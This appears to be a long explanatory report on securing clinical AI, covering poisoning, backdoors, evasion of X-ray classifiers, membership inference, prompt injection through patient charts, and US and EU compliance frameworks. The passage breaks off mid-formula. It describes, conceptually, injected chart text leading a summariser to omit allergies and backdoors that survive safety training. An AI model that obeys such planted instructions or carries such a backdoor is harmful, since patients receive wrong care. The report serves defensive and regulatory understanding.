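# Securing AI in healthcare: compliance frameworks and defences built into models

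## Clinical AI systems and how they can be attacked

Clinical AI is software that helps to diagnose, treat or look after patients and that learns its behaviour from data. Developers build a model, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure changes the weights until the model's outputs fit a large set of examples, so developers don't have to write out rules for tasks such as spotting pneumonia on a scan. Hospitals have used these systems mostly to read images, but they now also use language models, which take in and produce text, to write notes, summarise records and reply to patients.

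Systems that learn from data can be attacked in ways that older software cannot. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of these attacks, classifies them by the stage at which they occur, the attacker's goal, and what the attacker can access or already knows. Access matters a good deal to a hospital, because an attack that needs control of the training data poses a very different risk from one that needs only a login or a letter addressed to the right clinic.

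### Kinds of clinical AI and who is responsible for them

An image classifier takes in a picture and returns a label or a probability. Most of the AI products that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised as medical devices are classifiers or other imaging tools. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* counts 1,094 radiology devices among the 1,430 authorised up to the end of 2025. A doctor usually looks at the image as well. An exception is IDx-DR, which Aldosari (2026) describes in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* as an autonomous system for finding diabetic damage to the retina.

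Language models do more varied work. Duke Health, a hospital group in North Carolina, built a tool called Scout that summarises a patient's entire electronic record, sometimes thousands of pages, in one to three minutes. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Duke Health’s answer to EHR information overload*, every claim in the summary links to its source in the chart, and since July 2026 any Duke physician who completes the training can use the tool. Other language models talk to patients directly. TechTarget's *Epic's Ask Emmie offers EHR-backed AI chatbot option for patients* (2026) describes one that answers health questions using the patient's chart.

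Transcription tools, often called AI scribes, turn the conversation in the consulting room into a draft note. Some already do more, such as AI Charting from the records company Epic, which also recommends orders (TechTarget, *Epic's AI Charting goes live*, 2026). Agents go further still, as they are programs that call a language model repeatedly and use its outputs to carry out steps in other software, such as looking something up or booking an appointment. In October 2026 Epic gave its agents the ability to fetch information and perform tasks in other companies' applications (Landi, *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*, 2026).

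Manufacturers, software vendors, hospitals and regulators share responsibility for these systems. Specialist manufacturers make most imaging devices. Epic supplies AI inside its record system, and more than 85% of its customers use some of it, according to TechTarget's *Epic doubles down on AI growth with rapid capability expansion*. Hospitals buy these products, and some, like Duke, build their own or assemble custom agents from a vendor's kit. A single tool may therefore combine a language model from one company, a record system from another, and connections set up by the hospital's own staff. The FDA examines medical devices before manufacturers may sell them (premarket review), while privacy laws such as HIPAA in the United States and the GDPR in the European Union govern the use of patient data. Premarket review assesses one product for one stated use, so general-purpose models, which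 have many uses, fit awkwardly into it.

### A chest X-ray classifier

Developers of a pneumonia classifier, for example, gather chest X-rays from hospitals or public collections, each labelled with whether the patient had the disease. They fit the model's weights to these examples, then test it on images they had set aside. In the hospital, the software takes each new X-ray from the image archive (PACS) and returns an estimate such as "78% chance of pneumonia". A radiologist sees that figure next to the image, or the software uses it to prioritise images for the radiologist.

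An attacker can compromise a model before it is used on patients by data poisoning, which means planting false or altered examples in the data from which the model learns. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which an insider with access to the image archive poisons a pneumonia classifier without touching its code or the computers that train it. Radiology technicians, data analysts and research coordinators all routinely handle such data, so many people have the necessary access. In the scenario, the trained model misses pneumonia more often in one demographic group. Those patients are treated late, and the errors resemble the unequal care that hospitals already know about. The scenario is a threat model, not a report of a real attack, and Abtahi and colleagues rate their confidence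 in it as medium.

Poisoning can also leave a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a model might classify every X-ray with a certain faint mark as normal but handle all other X-rays correctly. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only kind in the literature that need control of both the training data and the later inputs, because someone has to put the trigger into the scan. That requirement weakens if the trigger is a feature some patients already have, as in the demographic scenario, because the insider could then plant the training examples and do nothing more.

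Once the classifier is in use, the attacker can alter the scans it receives. An evasion attack is a small deliberate change to an input that makes a trained model give a wrong output. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) shows a chest X-ray beside an altered version that looks the same to the eye. The attacker can also choose which wrong output the model gives, such as classifying a diseased lung as normal. To do this, the attacker needs a way to change the image between the scanner and the model. More than 90% of healthcare institutions use a PACS image archive, by the paper's figures, and many of these archives lack modern security features. Knowing the model's inner workings helps the attacker but may not be necessary. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) notes that changes that fool one chest X-ray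 model may also fool models of a different design.

The harm from evasion depends on how the clinic uses the software's output. The altered image looks unchanged to a radiologist, who still sees the disease, so the attack achieves little if the radiologist reads every image with equal care. But a sick patient may wait longer for a diagnosis or be sent home without one if the software moves "normal" images to the end of the reading queue or clears them without human review.

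A privacy attack uses a model's outputs to learn about the patients in its training data, without changing the diagnosis. The most common test case is membership inference, in which the attacker tries to determine whether a given person's record was in the training set. It works because models tend to be slightly more confident about examples they trained on. To attack an X-ray model, the attacker needs the person's X-ray, or something close to it, and must be able to submit an image and see the prediction, as an ordinary user can. In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) tested this attack on two openly available chest X-ray models. It scored 0.61 and 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The members and non-members in that test came from different hospitals, so the scores are not directly comparable with standard benchmarks.

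Those averages also obscure the risk to individual patients. When Knolle and colleagues measured attack success patient by patient on seven clinical datasets, they found a small subset who were highly exposed even where overall success was close to guessing. Learning that someone was in the training set may reveal only a past hospital visit if the model was trained on the general population, but it reveals a cancer diagnosis if the model was trained only on cancer patients. Federated learning, in which several hospitals train one shared model by exchanging model updates while each keeps its own patient data, does not protect against this attack, because the attack works on the finished model.

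The remaining class of attack, prompt injection, can affect language models that accept images, but not plain classifiers, which take no instructions. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which instructions hidden in pictures made such models worse at detecting malignant lesions.

### A language model that summarises patient records

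A record summariser has a longer supply chain. A company first trains a general model on a very large body of text, much of it from the web. A vendor or hospital may then fine-tune the model (train it a little further) on clinical notes, or connect it to the record system unchanged. When a doctor asks for a summary, the software combines the developer's standing instructions, the doctor's request and the text of the chart into a prompt. The model writes the summary by repeatedly predicting a likely next token (a word or part of a word). The doctor reads the summary and decides what to do for the patient.

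Attackers can poison a clinical AI system in several ways. They can publish false medical claims where a developer will collect them for training, tamper with the notes a hospital uses for fine-tuning, or alter the weights of a free model and put it up for download. Goh and colleagues consider altered models a particular worry for healthcare, because privacy rules push hospitals towards open models they can run on their own machines. A poisoned model might produce a summary with incorrect information about a drug's risks, perhaps only when a certain phrase appears in the chart.

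A more distinctive danger is prompt injection through the patient's chart. Prompt injection means placing text in a language model's input that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. The user types this text in direct injection, while in indirect injection a third party puts it in a document the system later reads, and the user is often the victim. For a summariser, the document could be an imported note or an outside letter, as Goh and colleagues observe. The attacker then needs only a way to get text into a patient's record, without a hospital account or any knowledge of the model. Patients, other clinics and insurers send in documents every day.

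A successful injection could make the summary leave out an allergy or report a fabricated test result. Source links like Scout's help with the fabricated result, because a doctor can follow the link and find nothing to support it. They help much less with the missing allergy, which has no link to follow. *MPIB* (2026), a set of 9,697 medical test cases for prompt injection, scores clinical harm separately from whether the model obeyed the injected text, so that an odd format and a dangerous dose don't count as the same failure.

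Evasion attacks also exist for text, where slight changes to the wording or characters can lead a model to misjudge its input. Privacy attacks are more direct than they are with the classifier, because a language model can memorise passages from its training data and reproduce them when prompted in the right way. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models*, a 2026 review, reports that medical models have reproduced patient details. Unusual text is the most exposed, so a patient with a rare disease is at more risk than one with a common cold. The attacker only needs to be able to query the model. Injection can also leak patient information, but it does so from the records open to the tool at that moment, so keeping patient notes out of the training data would not prevent it.

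The risk in this example is greater if the summariser becomes an agent. A doctor may catch a false sentence in a summary, but an agent with permission to edit the medication list could act on an injected instruction before anyone reads its output.

### Why these attacks differ from an ordinary software flaw

Security work on ordinary software mostly consists of someone finding faulty code, the maker correcting it, and customers installing the correction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, discusses the best-known example, SQL injection. An attacker types database commands into something like a web form, and careless code passes them to the database, which runs them. Programmers can eliminate the problem by sending user input to the database separately from their own commands, so that the database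 can never interpret the input as a command.

A language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. It receives the developer's instructions and the text of the patient's chart as a single sequence of tokens and predicts the next token. Developers can mark the chart as data, or train the model to give less weight to instructions inside it, and David C expects such measures to make an attack less likely. But these measures don't create a separation within the underlying technology, and David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is.

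The X-ray classifier's weakness is in its weights. The code runs as written, so an engineer could read every line and find nothing wrong. An evasion attack exploits the boundary the model learned between healthy and diseased lungs, while a poisoning attack makes the model learn a false association. Vassilev and colleagues note that organisations may be unable to audit weights as they would open-source code. An ordinary accuracy test does not rule out a backdoor either, because a backdoored model behaves normally on clean images, as *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) notes for medical imaging.

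There is also no obvious patch to send out. Retraining the model helps only if someone has found and removed the bad examples. Further training of a compromised model may not repair it. Goh and colleagues cite research by the AI company Anthropic in which backdoors in language models survived all three main methods developers use to make models safe.

The contrast has limits, because clinical AI runs on ordinary computers and some of these attacks depend on flaws in them. Someone who wants to alter X-rays must first get into the archive. A hospital can block that access with conventional security, although the classifier remains as easy to fool as before. The same measures don't stop an instruction in a referral letter, because the hospital routinely accepts and files such letters.

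### Three kinds of remedy

A *compliance framework* is a law, regulatory guidance or standard that an organisation meets by following set processes and documenting them. For example, Section 524B of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act places cybersecurity duties on the makers of medical devices that have software and connectivity. A *model-level defence* is a change to a model's training data, training method or inference (the computation that turns an input into an output) that makes the model itself harder to manipulate. In adversarial training, for instance, developers include manipulated inputs among the training examples so that the model learns to handle them correctly. A *system-level safeguard* is a control outside the model, such as limited permissions, input checks, logging or human approval. Goh and colleagues give the example of a discharge assistant that can prepare changes to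 a patient's medication but cannot enter them until a clinician approves.

Some people favour compliance, arguing that security duties binding every manufacturer and hospital, enforced by a regulator, can reduce the risk to a tolerable level. Others would harden the model itself, because they think the weakness lies in what it has learned. A third group expects some manipulation to succeed whatever anyone does, so they want designers to put safeguards around the model that limit the damage.

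The positions overlap, because a law or standard can demand either of the technical remedies. For example, David C's advice on safeguards follows the headings of a European standard on baseline security for AI systems. Much therefore depends on what existing frameworks require of a manufacturer or a hospital, and on how well each technical remedy withstands an attacker who knows it is there.

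## The case for compliance frameworks

A hospital that buys a pneumonia classifier can check its accuracy on local patients, but it rarely sees the training data and has no practical way to search the weights for a backdoor. The manufacturer can do much more, but it may prefer to spend the money on features that customers notice. Supporters of compliance frameworks point out that few hospitals could make all their suppliers look for weaknesses, explain what they found before selling a product, and keep looking afterwards, whereas a regulator can require this of every manufacturer.

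### The argument for binding rules

*Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA's final guidance for manufacturers, treats security as part of whether a device is safe and effective. The agency argues that a manufacturer can reasonably control the risks if it builds security into every stage of a product's life, from design to retirement. The FDA can act on this view through premarket review.

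Industry bodies make a similar argument about hospitals. The *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026) warns that AI systems without proper governance can leak data, disrupt operations or fail catastrophically, and says named people should answer for each system from purchase to disposal. The Health Sector Coordinating Council, a coalition whose cybersecurity group has almost 500 members, including hospitals, device makers and insurers, published the guide. The American Hospital Association (2026) called it a "must-read".

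The case for compliance frameworks is that a disciplined process, with someone accountable for it, will reduce the risk to a level that patients and doctors can accept. Neither body promises complete protection. The FDA accepts that no device can be completely secure, and the statute it enforces requires "reasonable assurance".

Binding rules apply to careless companies as well as careful ones, and the FDA interprets its authority broadly. McCarty (2025) reported in *FDA retains non-statutory definition of cyber device in final guidance* that the agency applies its guidance to any device with software, although the statute seems narrower. Rules also assign responsibility. A classifier may contain other companies' software and run on a hospital's network, but the company that applies to sell it has to account for the risks from those components.

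A regulator can also refuse a product. The FDA gives the hypothetical example of alarm software for a nursing station that lacks the encryption needed against a newly discovered threat. Its reviewers would ask for more data and would probably reject the application if the answer were inadequate. The example counters the complaint that compliance produces only paperwork, because it shows that a missing technical defence can keep a product off the market.

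### What section 524B requires of a manufacturer

Congress added section 524B to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022, and it has applied to new submissions since 29 March 2023. The maker of a pneumonia classifier would first check whether its product is a *cyber device*, which is a device that contains software, can connect to the internet, and has technical features that could be vulnerable to a cyber threat. The FDA treats a device with a USB port or a Bluetooth chip as able to connect, even if the manufacturer never intended it to go online. A classifier that fetches X-rays from a hospital's image archive clearly qualifies.

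The company then applies for permission to sell. Most AI devices reach the market through a route called 510(k), according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). On this route the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Section 524B adds three duties for cyber devices:

- **A plan for after the sale.** The company must set out how it will monitor, identify and fix vulnerabilities in a reasonable time. The plan has to include a procedure for disclosing flaws, including those that outside researchers report.
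- **Secure processes.** The company must design, develop and maintain "processes and procedures" that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure. It must release patches on a regular cycle for known unacceptable vulnerabilities, and as soon as possible for critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks.
- **A software bill of materials.** This is a list of the product's software components, whether commercial, open-source or off-the-shelf. When someone finds a flaw in a widely used component, the list makes it possible to tell which devices contain it.

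A company that violates the requirement for secure processes and patches commits a prohibited act under the statute. Congress allowed, but did not oblige, the FDA to add requirements by regulation.

Older rules also apply. Device manufacturers must run a quality management system, and since 2 February 2026 the regulation that requires this has incorporated the international standard ISO 13485. The standard covers risk management and requires a company to check that the finished product suits its intended use.

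These duties are all binding, and they are broad enough to cover attacks on a model. A company could hardly give reasonable assurance about a classifier if it had ignored poisoning. But section 524B does not mention training data or weights, and its specific duties suit ordinary software better. A software bill of materials would list the machine-learning library inside the classifier, but not the hospitals that supplied the X-rays. The FDA describes a patch as an action that modifies device code, whereas retraining a poisoned model changes its weights and may leave the code unchanged.

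### What the FDA's final guidance recommends

The FDA explains how to meet these duties in the guidance it reissued on 3 February 2026. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that the agency used a procedure reserved for minor changes, mainly to align the text with the new quality regulation. The guidance is advisory, so the FDA uses "should" for steps it recommends, and a company may take another route that satisfies the law. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026), an article by three lawyers, also says that the guidance mandates no specific technical measures. The lawyers still tell manufacturers to make sure they meet the FDA's expectations.

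A company that followed the advice would start with a threat model, a structured account of how someone might attack the system and what would stop them. The FDA suggests assuming that the attacker controls the hospital network and can alter, drop or replay the data on it. Under that assumption, the threat model for a chest X-ray classifier would include evasion attacks, because scans arriving from the archive could have been altered.

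The company would then rate each risk by how easily someone could exploit it. The FDA prefers this to estimating probabilities because it thinks nobody can calculate the likelihood of a cyber incident from past data. Next, the company would choose controls, such as user authentication, encryption and logging, and give reviewers evidence that each is in place and works. It would also supply diagrams of the system, including one that covers attacks that could harm many patients at once.

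Testing includes feeding the product malformed inputs to see whether it fails (*fuzz testing*) and trying to break in as an attacker would (*penetration testing*). The FDA wants a penetration test report to state how independent and expert the testers were, how long they worked, what methods they used and what they found. A company may leave a finding unfixed, or defer it to a later release, if it gives its reasons. After release, it should test again at regular intervals, such as every year. The workload grows with the risk. An unconnected thermometer needs few controls, but one in a safety-critical control loop needs many more.

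Much of this advice would make a classifier harder for an attacker to reach, but some of it fits learned models poorly. The FDA recommends cryptographic checks on incoming data but acknowledges that they do not verify whether the data are valid. The same is true of training data: if an insider labels a diseased lung as healthy before anyone signs the file, the file will still pass the check.

The FDA's advice on modifications is also awkward. It asks for less documentation when a change is unlikely to affect security, and one of its examples is an algorithm change that does not affect the software's architecture, structure or connections. Retraining a classifier on new X-rays seems to fit that description, but new training data can introduce poisoned examples. The FDA intends to consider known security concerns in every premarket review, whatever the change, but some changes do not go through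 a new review. The Congressional Research Service describes the *predetermined change control plan*, in which a manufacturer sets out future modifications in advance and does not have to file a new submission for each one.

### The draft guidance on AI-enabled devices

The FDA deals with attacks on models most directly in a separate draft document, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which it published for comment on 7 January 2025 with "Not for Implementation" printed on every page. It is still not final. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported on 2 October 2026 that finishing it was among the agency's top priorities for the following twelve months.

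The draft lists seven risks that a cyberattack could create or worsen in an AI device.

| Risk | How an attacker could bring it about |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Putting fake or maliciously altered data into what the model learns from |
| Model inversion or stealing | Using forged or altered data to infer details of the model or to copy it |
| Model evasion | Crafting inputs that the model will misclassify |
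| Data leakage | Exploiting a vulnerability to reach the data used to train or run the model |
| Overfitting | Deliberately fitting the model too closely to some data, so that it copes badly with altered patient data |
| Model bias | Manipulating training data to add or amplify a bias, or planting a backdoor that triggers biased behaviour |
| Performance drift | Shifting the input data over time so that the model becomes less accurate |

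The FDA's list omits prompt injection, although the agency presents the entries only as examples. This omission has mattered little so far for the devices the FDA reviews because, according to the Congressional Research Service, the agency did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device by June 2026.

The FDA recommends that manufacturers extend their ordinary security documents to cover the AI model. The threat model and risk assessment should address anything specific to AI. Manufacturers should describe how they prevent data leakage, including access controls, any encryption, and the removal of identifying details from patient data. They should also explain why their security testing suits the model's risks. That testing should include at least fuzz testing and penetration testing.

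The draft then gives examples of technical controls. A company might counter poisoning by validating, authenticating and cleaning its data, looking for anomalies, and using cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the file. The suggestions for countering forged data meant to bias or overfit the model include continuous performance monitoring and differential privacy, which protects individual records in a dataset. The FDA suggests countering evasion with strict checks that inputs match the expected pattern and with adversarial training, which it also lists as an option against poisoning.

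The FDA warns that adversarial training may reduce a model's accuracy, and it asks companies that use the technique to explain how they managed the trade-off. To explain this convincingly, a company would have to measure both the model's *clean accuracy* (how often it is right on ordinary inputs) and its *robust accuracy* (how often it is right on inputs that an attacker has altered).

These passages are good evidence that a framework can call for technical defences as well as documents. They are weaker evidence that the current US framework does so, because the FDA asks companies to "consider" the controls, in a draft that would be nonbinding even if finalised. A manufacturer could use none of them without breaking a rule if it had another way of showing that its device was secure.

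### How recommendations gain force

Standards bodies have begun to add detail. In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), which writes standards for medical technology, published *Cybersecurity considerations unique to machine learning* (CR515). This consensus report describes threats specific to devices that learn from data, and covers data collection, design, deployment, use and maintenance.

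According to *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, CR515 sets out 15 types of threat, including data or model poisoning, evasion, membership inference, tampering with a model's predictions as they are output, and compromised machine-learning libraries. The report supplements an AAMI standard on security risk management by showing how to model these threats, relate them to patient safety and reduce them at each stage.

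In March 2026 AAMI (2026) announced that the FDA had added CR515 to its database of recognised consensus standards, and the trade journalist Arnett gives the effective date as 19 February. Recognition does not make CR515 compulsory, but Arnett writes that it gives manufacturers a clearer reference point and hospitals another document to ask about when they buy equipment. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has also issued guidance on applying the medical-device risk standard ISO 14971 to machine learning. The guidance covers information security, but ISO specifies that it does not change the standard's requirements.

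The FDA's advice can still have practical force because the agency also decides whether a product may be sold. Hogan Lovells reports a "dramatic increase" in the number of security questions the FDA asks about AI devices, including questions on data poisoning and on how companies manage and control their data. Some of the firm's clients were surprised to get detailed questions about products with only a single USB port. The firm gives no figures and sells advice on this subject, so its account shows that the questions are increasing but not how quickly. It does suggest that reviewers are already asking about the risks described in the 2025 draft, without waiting for it to become final.

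Defenders of compliance think the system should work this way. A manufacturer with an application pending has a strong reason to answer the reviewer's question, whatever the legal status of the document that prompted it. But outsiders cannot easily tell which answers reviewers found good enough. A reviewer might accept a description of access controls from one company and press another for test results.

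### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

European law is more explicit. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices, to achieve and maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. It also lists specific attacks and requires providers to adopt, "where appropriate", technical solutions that include "measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" them.

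The list covers data poisoning and *model poisoning*, in which an attacker tampers with a pre-trained component that the developer builds on. It also covers inputs designed to make a model err, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. The provider of the pneumonia classifier would have to consider where its X-rays came from, whether someone had altered the general image model it started with, and how an altered scan would affect the classifier. These duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices, but they are part of a binding law, whereas the equivalent list in the United States appears in a draft recommendation.

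Even so, Article 15 sets no numerical threshold. It requires an "appropriate" level, so providers must judge how much protection the circumstances call for, subject to later standards and assessors' expectations. Providers must declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use, and the European Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness, which suggests that the legislators did not think adequate ones already existed.

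### Voluntary frameworks for hospitals and vendors

Section 524B applies to manufacturers. A hospital that connects a language model to its record system has privacy duties under HIPAA, but it has to turn to voluntary frameworks for detailed advice on attacks against the model.

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's guide, released in June 2026, is the most specific to healthcare. It uses "must" for baseline requirements, but adoption is voluntary, and the guide advises hospitals that adopt it to turn each "must" into an enforceable internal rule. To address poisoning, it calls for checks on the integrity of training data, a search for anomalies, and openness from vendors about where their data came from. It also calls on hospitals to verify a model's digital signature before they deploy it.

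The guide covers prompt injection in more detail than the FDA's draft does. It lists clinical notes, faxes, outside records and patients' intake forms as possible routes. It calls for input filtering, output checks, and separation of instructions from clinical text, although a language model cannot fully guarantee that separation. Hospitals should also extend their incident plans to cover poisoning and injection, and decide in advance what would make them take an AI system out of service.

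The guide recommends independent penetration testing for systems that a hospital rates as high or critical risk, including attacks on the model such as prompt injection. It also recommends *red teaming*, in which specialists try to make the model produce harmful outputs or reveal patient data. This should happen before deployment, after major updates and at least once a year. A small hospital with few staff may rely on the vendor's test reports and add limited tests of its own connections.

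The guide also proposes an AI bill of materials that would name the underlying model, summarise where the fine-tuning data came from, and list outside services and known failure modes. This would fill part of the gap left by the software list in section 524B. But a hospital can obtain it only by contract, and a vendor that regards its data as proprietary may offer only a summary.

The guide recommends that organisations draw on two general frameworks that often appear beside it. The AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2023, organises the work into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. An organisation assigns responsibility, works out the context and risks of each system, assesses those risks, and acts on the most important ones. Security comes mainly under "measure", where the organisation is to evaluate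 and document a system's security and resilience. The organisation chooses the tests and decides what result is acceptable.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and internal audits through which an organisation controls its use of AI. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets these requirements. A hospital would learn from a vendor's certificate that the vendor has a working method for handling risks, which may well include attacks on models, but not how a particular classifier performs on altered X-rays.

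### Documented processes and measured results

Nearly all the requirements in these frameworks are *process requirements*, which specify what an organisation has to do and record, such as running a penetration test. Few are *outcome requirements*, which specify a result that the product has to achieve, such as a minimum robust accuracy. Section 524B explicitly requires manufacturers to maintain "processes and procedures", although the FDA can judge whether these provide reasonable assurance.

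The FDA's 2025 draft recommends more specific evidence for clinical performance than for security. For clinical performance, it recommends that manufacturers set their success criteria before the study begins, justify the number of patients, and report results for groups defined by features such as sex and age. For security, it recommends that they explain why their tests are appropriate. Reviewers can read the findings, but the draft does not ask for a robust accuracy figure or a target set in advance.

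Under the Health Sector Coordinating Council's guide, a hospital should reach at least level 4 on a five-point maturity scale before it deploys a high-risk system such as a diagnostic tool. The scale rates the hospital's governance, alignment with regulations and use of standards, so a hospital could score well and still deploy a classifier that a simple evasion attack would fool. The guide comes closer to an outcome test in its rule for updates, under which a hospital should halt deployment and investigate if a model performs materially worse after an update. That comparison would catch a general loss of accuracy, but it uses representative data rather than inputs designed to deceive the model.

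The claim that rules cover a product's whole life also needs qualifying. Manufacturers of cyber devices must keep watching for vulnerabilities and issuing patches after sale. Manufacturers must also report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. But the FDA generally does not require a 510(k) submission to include a plan for monitoring the model's performance, and a gradual decline in performance might be the only visible sign of some attacks. The Congressional Research Service reports that Congress has told the FDA to assess whether it needs new powers to oversee AI devices after deployment. Some of those involved think it does, while others consider its existing powers adequate.

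Supporters of process rules respond to calls for required outcomes by arguing that fixed technical thresholds would quickly go out of date. The FDA notes that security controls can become less effective as new methods of attack emerge, and it replaced its 2014 guidance partly because the threats had changed. It also lets manufacturers choose among several development frameworks to preserve flexibility. A company following a sound process would respond to new attacks as they appeared, which a fixed threshold would not require once the company had met it.

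Setting a single threshold for robust accuracy has further problems. A robust accuracy figure means little unless one knows which attack was used to measure it. A classifier might be right on 90% of images altered by a well-known method and do far worse against an *adaptive attacker*, who knows which defence is in use and designs the attack around it. Manufacturers would also have an incentive to tune their models to the official test. It would be hard to justify the same threshold for a system that diagnoses without a doctor and for one where a radiologist checks every output.

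These are good reasons not to write a pass mark into a statute, but much weaker reasons not to ask for a measurement. Encryption also changes over time, so the FDA tells manufacturers to use current NIST standards or something equally strong, and NIST can update the technical detail without Congress or the FDA rewriting anything. This arrangement would be difficult to copy in full for robustness, which has no standards as well established. The FDA could still ask each manufacturer to report robust accuracy against several named, current attacks, at least one of them adaptive, and to explain why the result is good enough for the way doctors will use the product.

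The FDA is already considering the use of measured results for generative AI devices. It published a discussion paper on them in August 2026. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says the FDA paper proposes assessing these devices somewhat as medicine assesses clinicians. A device would first go through benchmark tests of its clinical knowledge, safety behaviour and communication, and then have to perform as intended under real or clinically representative conditions. The FDA paper is not guidance and does not commit the agency to any action.

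## The case for defences built into the model

A pneumonia classifier may classify a diseased lung as healthy after someone changes an X-ray by a few grey levels, even if the manufacturer has encrypted every connection, patched all the software libraries and kept perfect records. Supporters of model-level defences argue that this weakness lies in what the model has learned, so the only way to remove it is to change what the model learns or how it arrives at an answer.

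Altered medical images are a good test of this argument because researchers can change an image by a fixed amount, keep everything else the same, and measure how often the model is right before and after.

### What an image classifier learns

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, ran an experiment that supports this view. They trained a classifier on medical images in the ordinary way. Then they took each training image that it had classified correctly, picked another class at random, and altered the image until the classifier assigned it to that class. No pixel changed by more than 4 grey levels out of 255, so a specialist would have noticed no difference. Finally, they labelled each altered image with the wrong class and trained a new classifier only on these images.

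To a radiologist, the new training set would look like ordinary scans with the wrong labels. If the slight changes were meaningless, a classifier trained on it should have been useless on genuine images. Instead it scored 81.62% on chest X-rays, where guessing would give 50%, and 59.24% on tissue images, where guessing would give 11%. (These are balanced accuracies, which average the results over the classes so that a common class does not dominate.)

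The faint patterns that an attacker manipulates therefore carry real information about disease, at least within one dataset. Mouton and colleagues call them nonrobust features. Ordinary training rewards a model only for correct answers, so the model learns these patterns along with the shadows and outlines that a radiologist would use. This makes its vulnerability to attack hard to separate from its accuracy.

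Different models also seem to learn similar patterns, so keeping a model secret gives its vendor only limited protection. In *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied large general models that developers use as a base for tools that read tissue slides. They used one model, UNI2-h, to design a single faint noise pattern, which they added to every image. UNI2-h's accuracy fell to 12.27%. The same pattern also reduced the accuracy of two models that were not used to design it, Virchow2 (from 97.23% to 25.52%) and Prov-Gigapath (from 96.42% to 48.69%). The effect was weaker on images from a different collection, where accuracy fell by about 20%.

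### Finlayson and the motive of insurance fraud

Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2018) applied the argument to medicine in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*. They built three classifiers, modelled on leading published systems, to detect diabetic eye disease, melanoma, and collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. An attacker with full access to the X-ray model could alter images to reduce its accuracy from 94.9% to zero. An attacker without that access could still reduce it to 15.1% by preparing the changes on a separately trained model of the same design. The melanoma model held up best against this second attack, but its accuracy still fell from 87.6% to 37.9%.

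A year later, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) asked who would want to attack medical AI in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, published in *Science*. The question was fair. When the Berkman Klein Center (2019), the Harvard institute where two of the authors worked, announced the article, it acknowledged that these attacks had yet to make much impact outside research.

Finlayson and colleagues saw money as the main motive for attacking medical AI. American insurers process billions of claims a year and increasingly use machine learning to decide which to pay. Some doctors already bill for more expensive services than they performed, and Finlayson and colleagues put medical fraud at $250 billion. They imagine an insurer that pays for removing a mole only if a melanoma classifier has examined a picture of it. A dishonest clinic might first submit pictures of other patients'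 moles. If the insurer then checked that each picture belonged to the right patient, the clinic could alter genuine pictures instead.

In this example, the clinic owns the camera, has a valid login and submits its own patient's picture, so encryption and access controls don't prevent the fraud. The insurer would need a classifier that the alteration couldn't fool, or some way to prove that the clinic had altered the picture. Human review might not catch the fraud either, because specialists often disagree about borderline moles and a careful fraudster would alter only pictures of those.

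The article also describes less clear-cut cases. A dermatologist may hold the camera at any angle, but some angles can change a classifier's answer. A doctor might add particular phrases to a record so that an insurer's software approves a painkiller the patient badly needs. A company running a drug trial might alter the scans taken after treatment.

Finlayson and colleagues described a convincing attacker, but their most concrete proposal was a remedy outside the model. The scanner or camera would store a digital fingerprint of each image, so that investigators could later detect a change. They did not conclude that hardening the model was the answer. The general-purpose defences of 2019 materially reduced accuracy, and they compared the contest to cat and mouse, because a defence fails if even one attack gets through. They also discussed the "procrastination principle" of the early internet,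 whose designers often left problems unsolved until they became pressing, and warned that acting too early could tie medicine to rules based on the wrong threats.

### Adversarial training

The best-established way to harden an image classifier is adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model while they train it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work uses:

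min over θ of E ( max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) )

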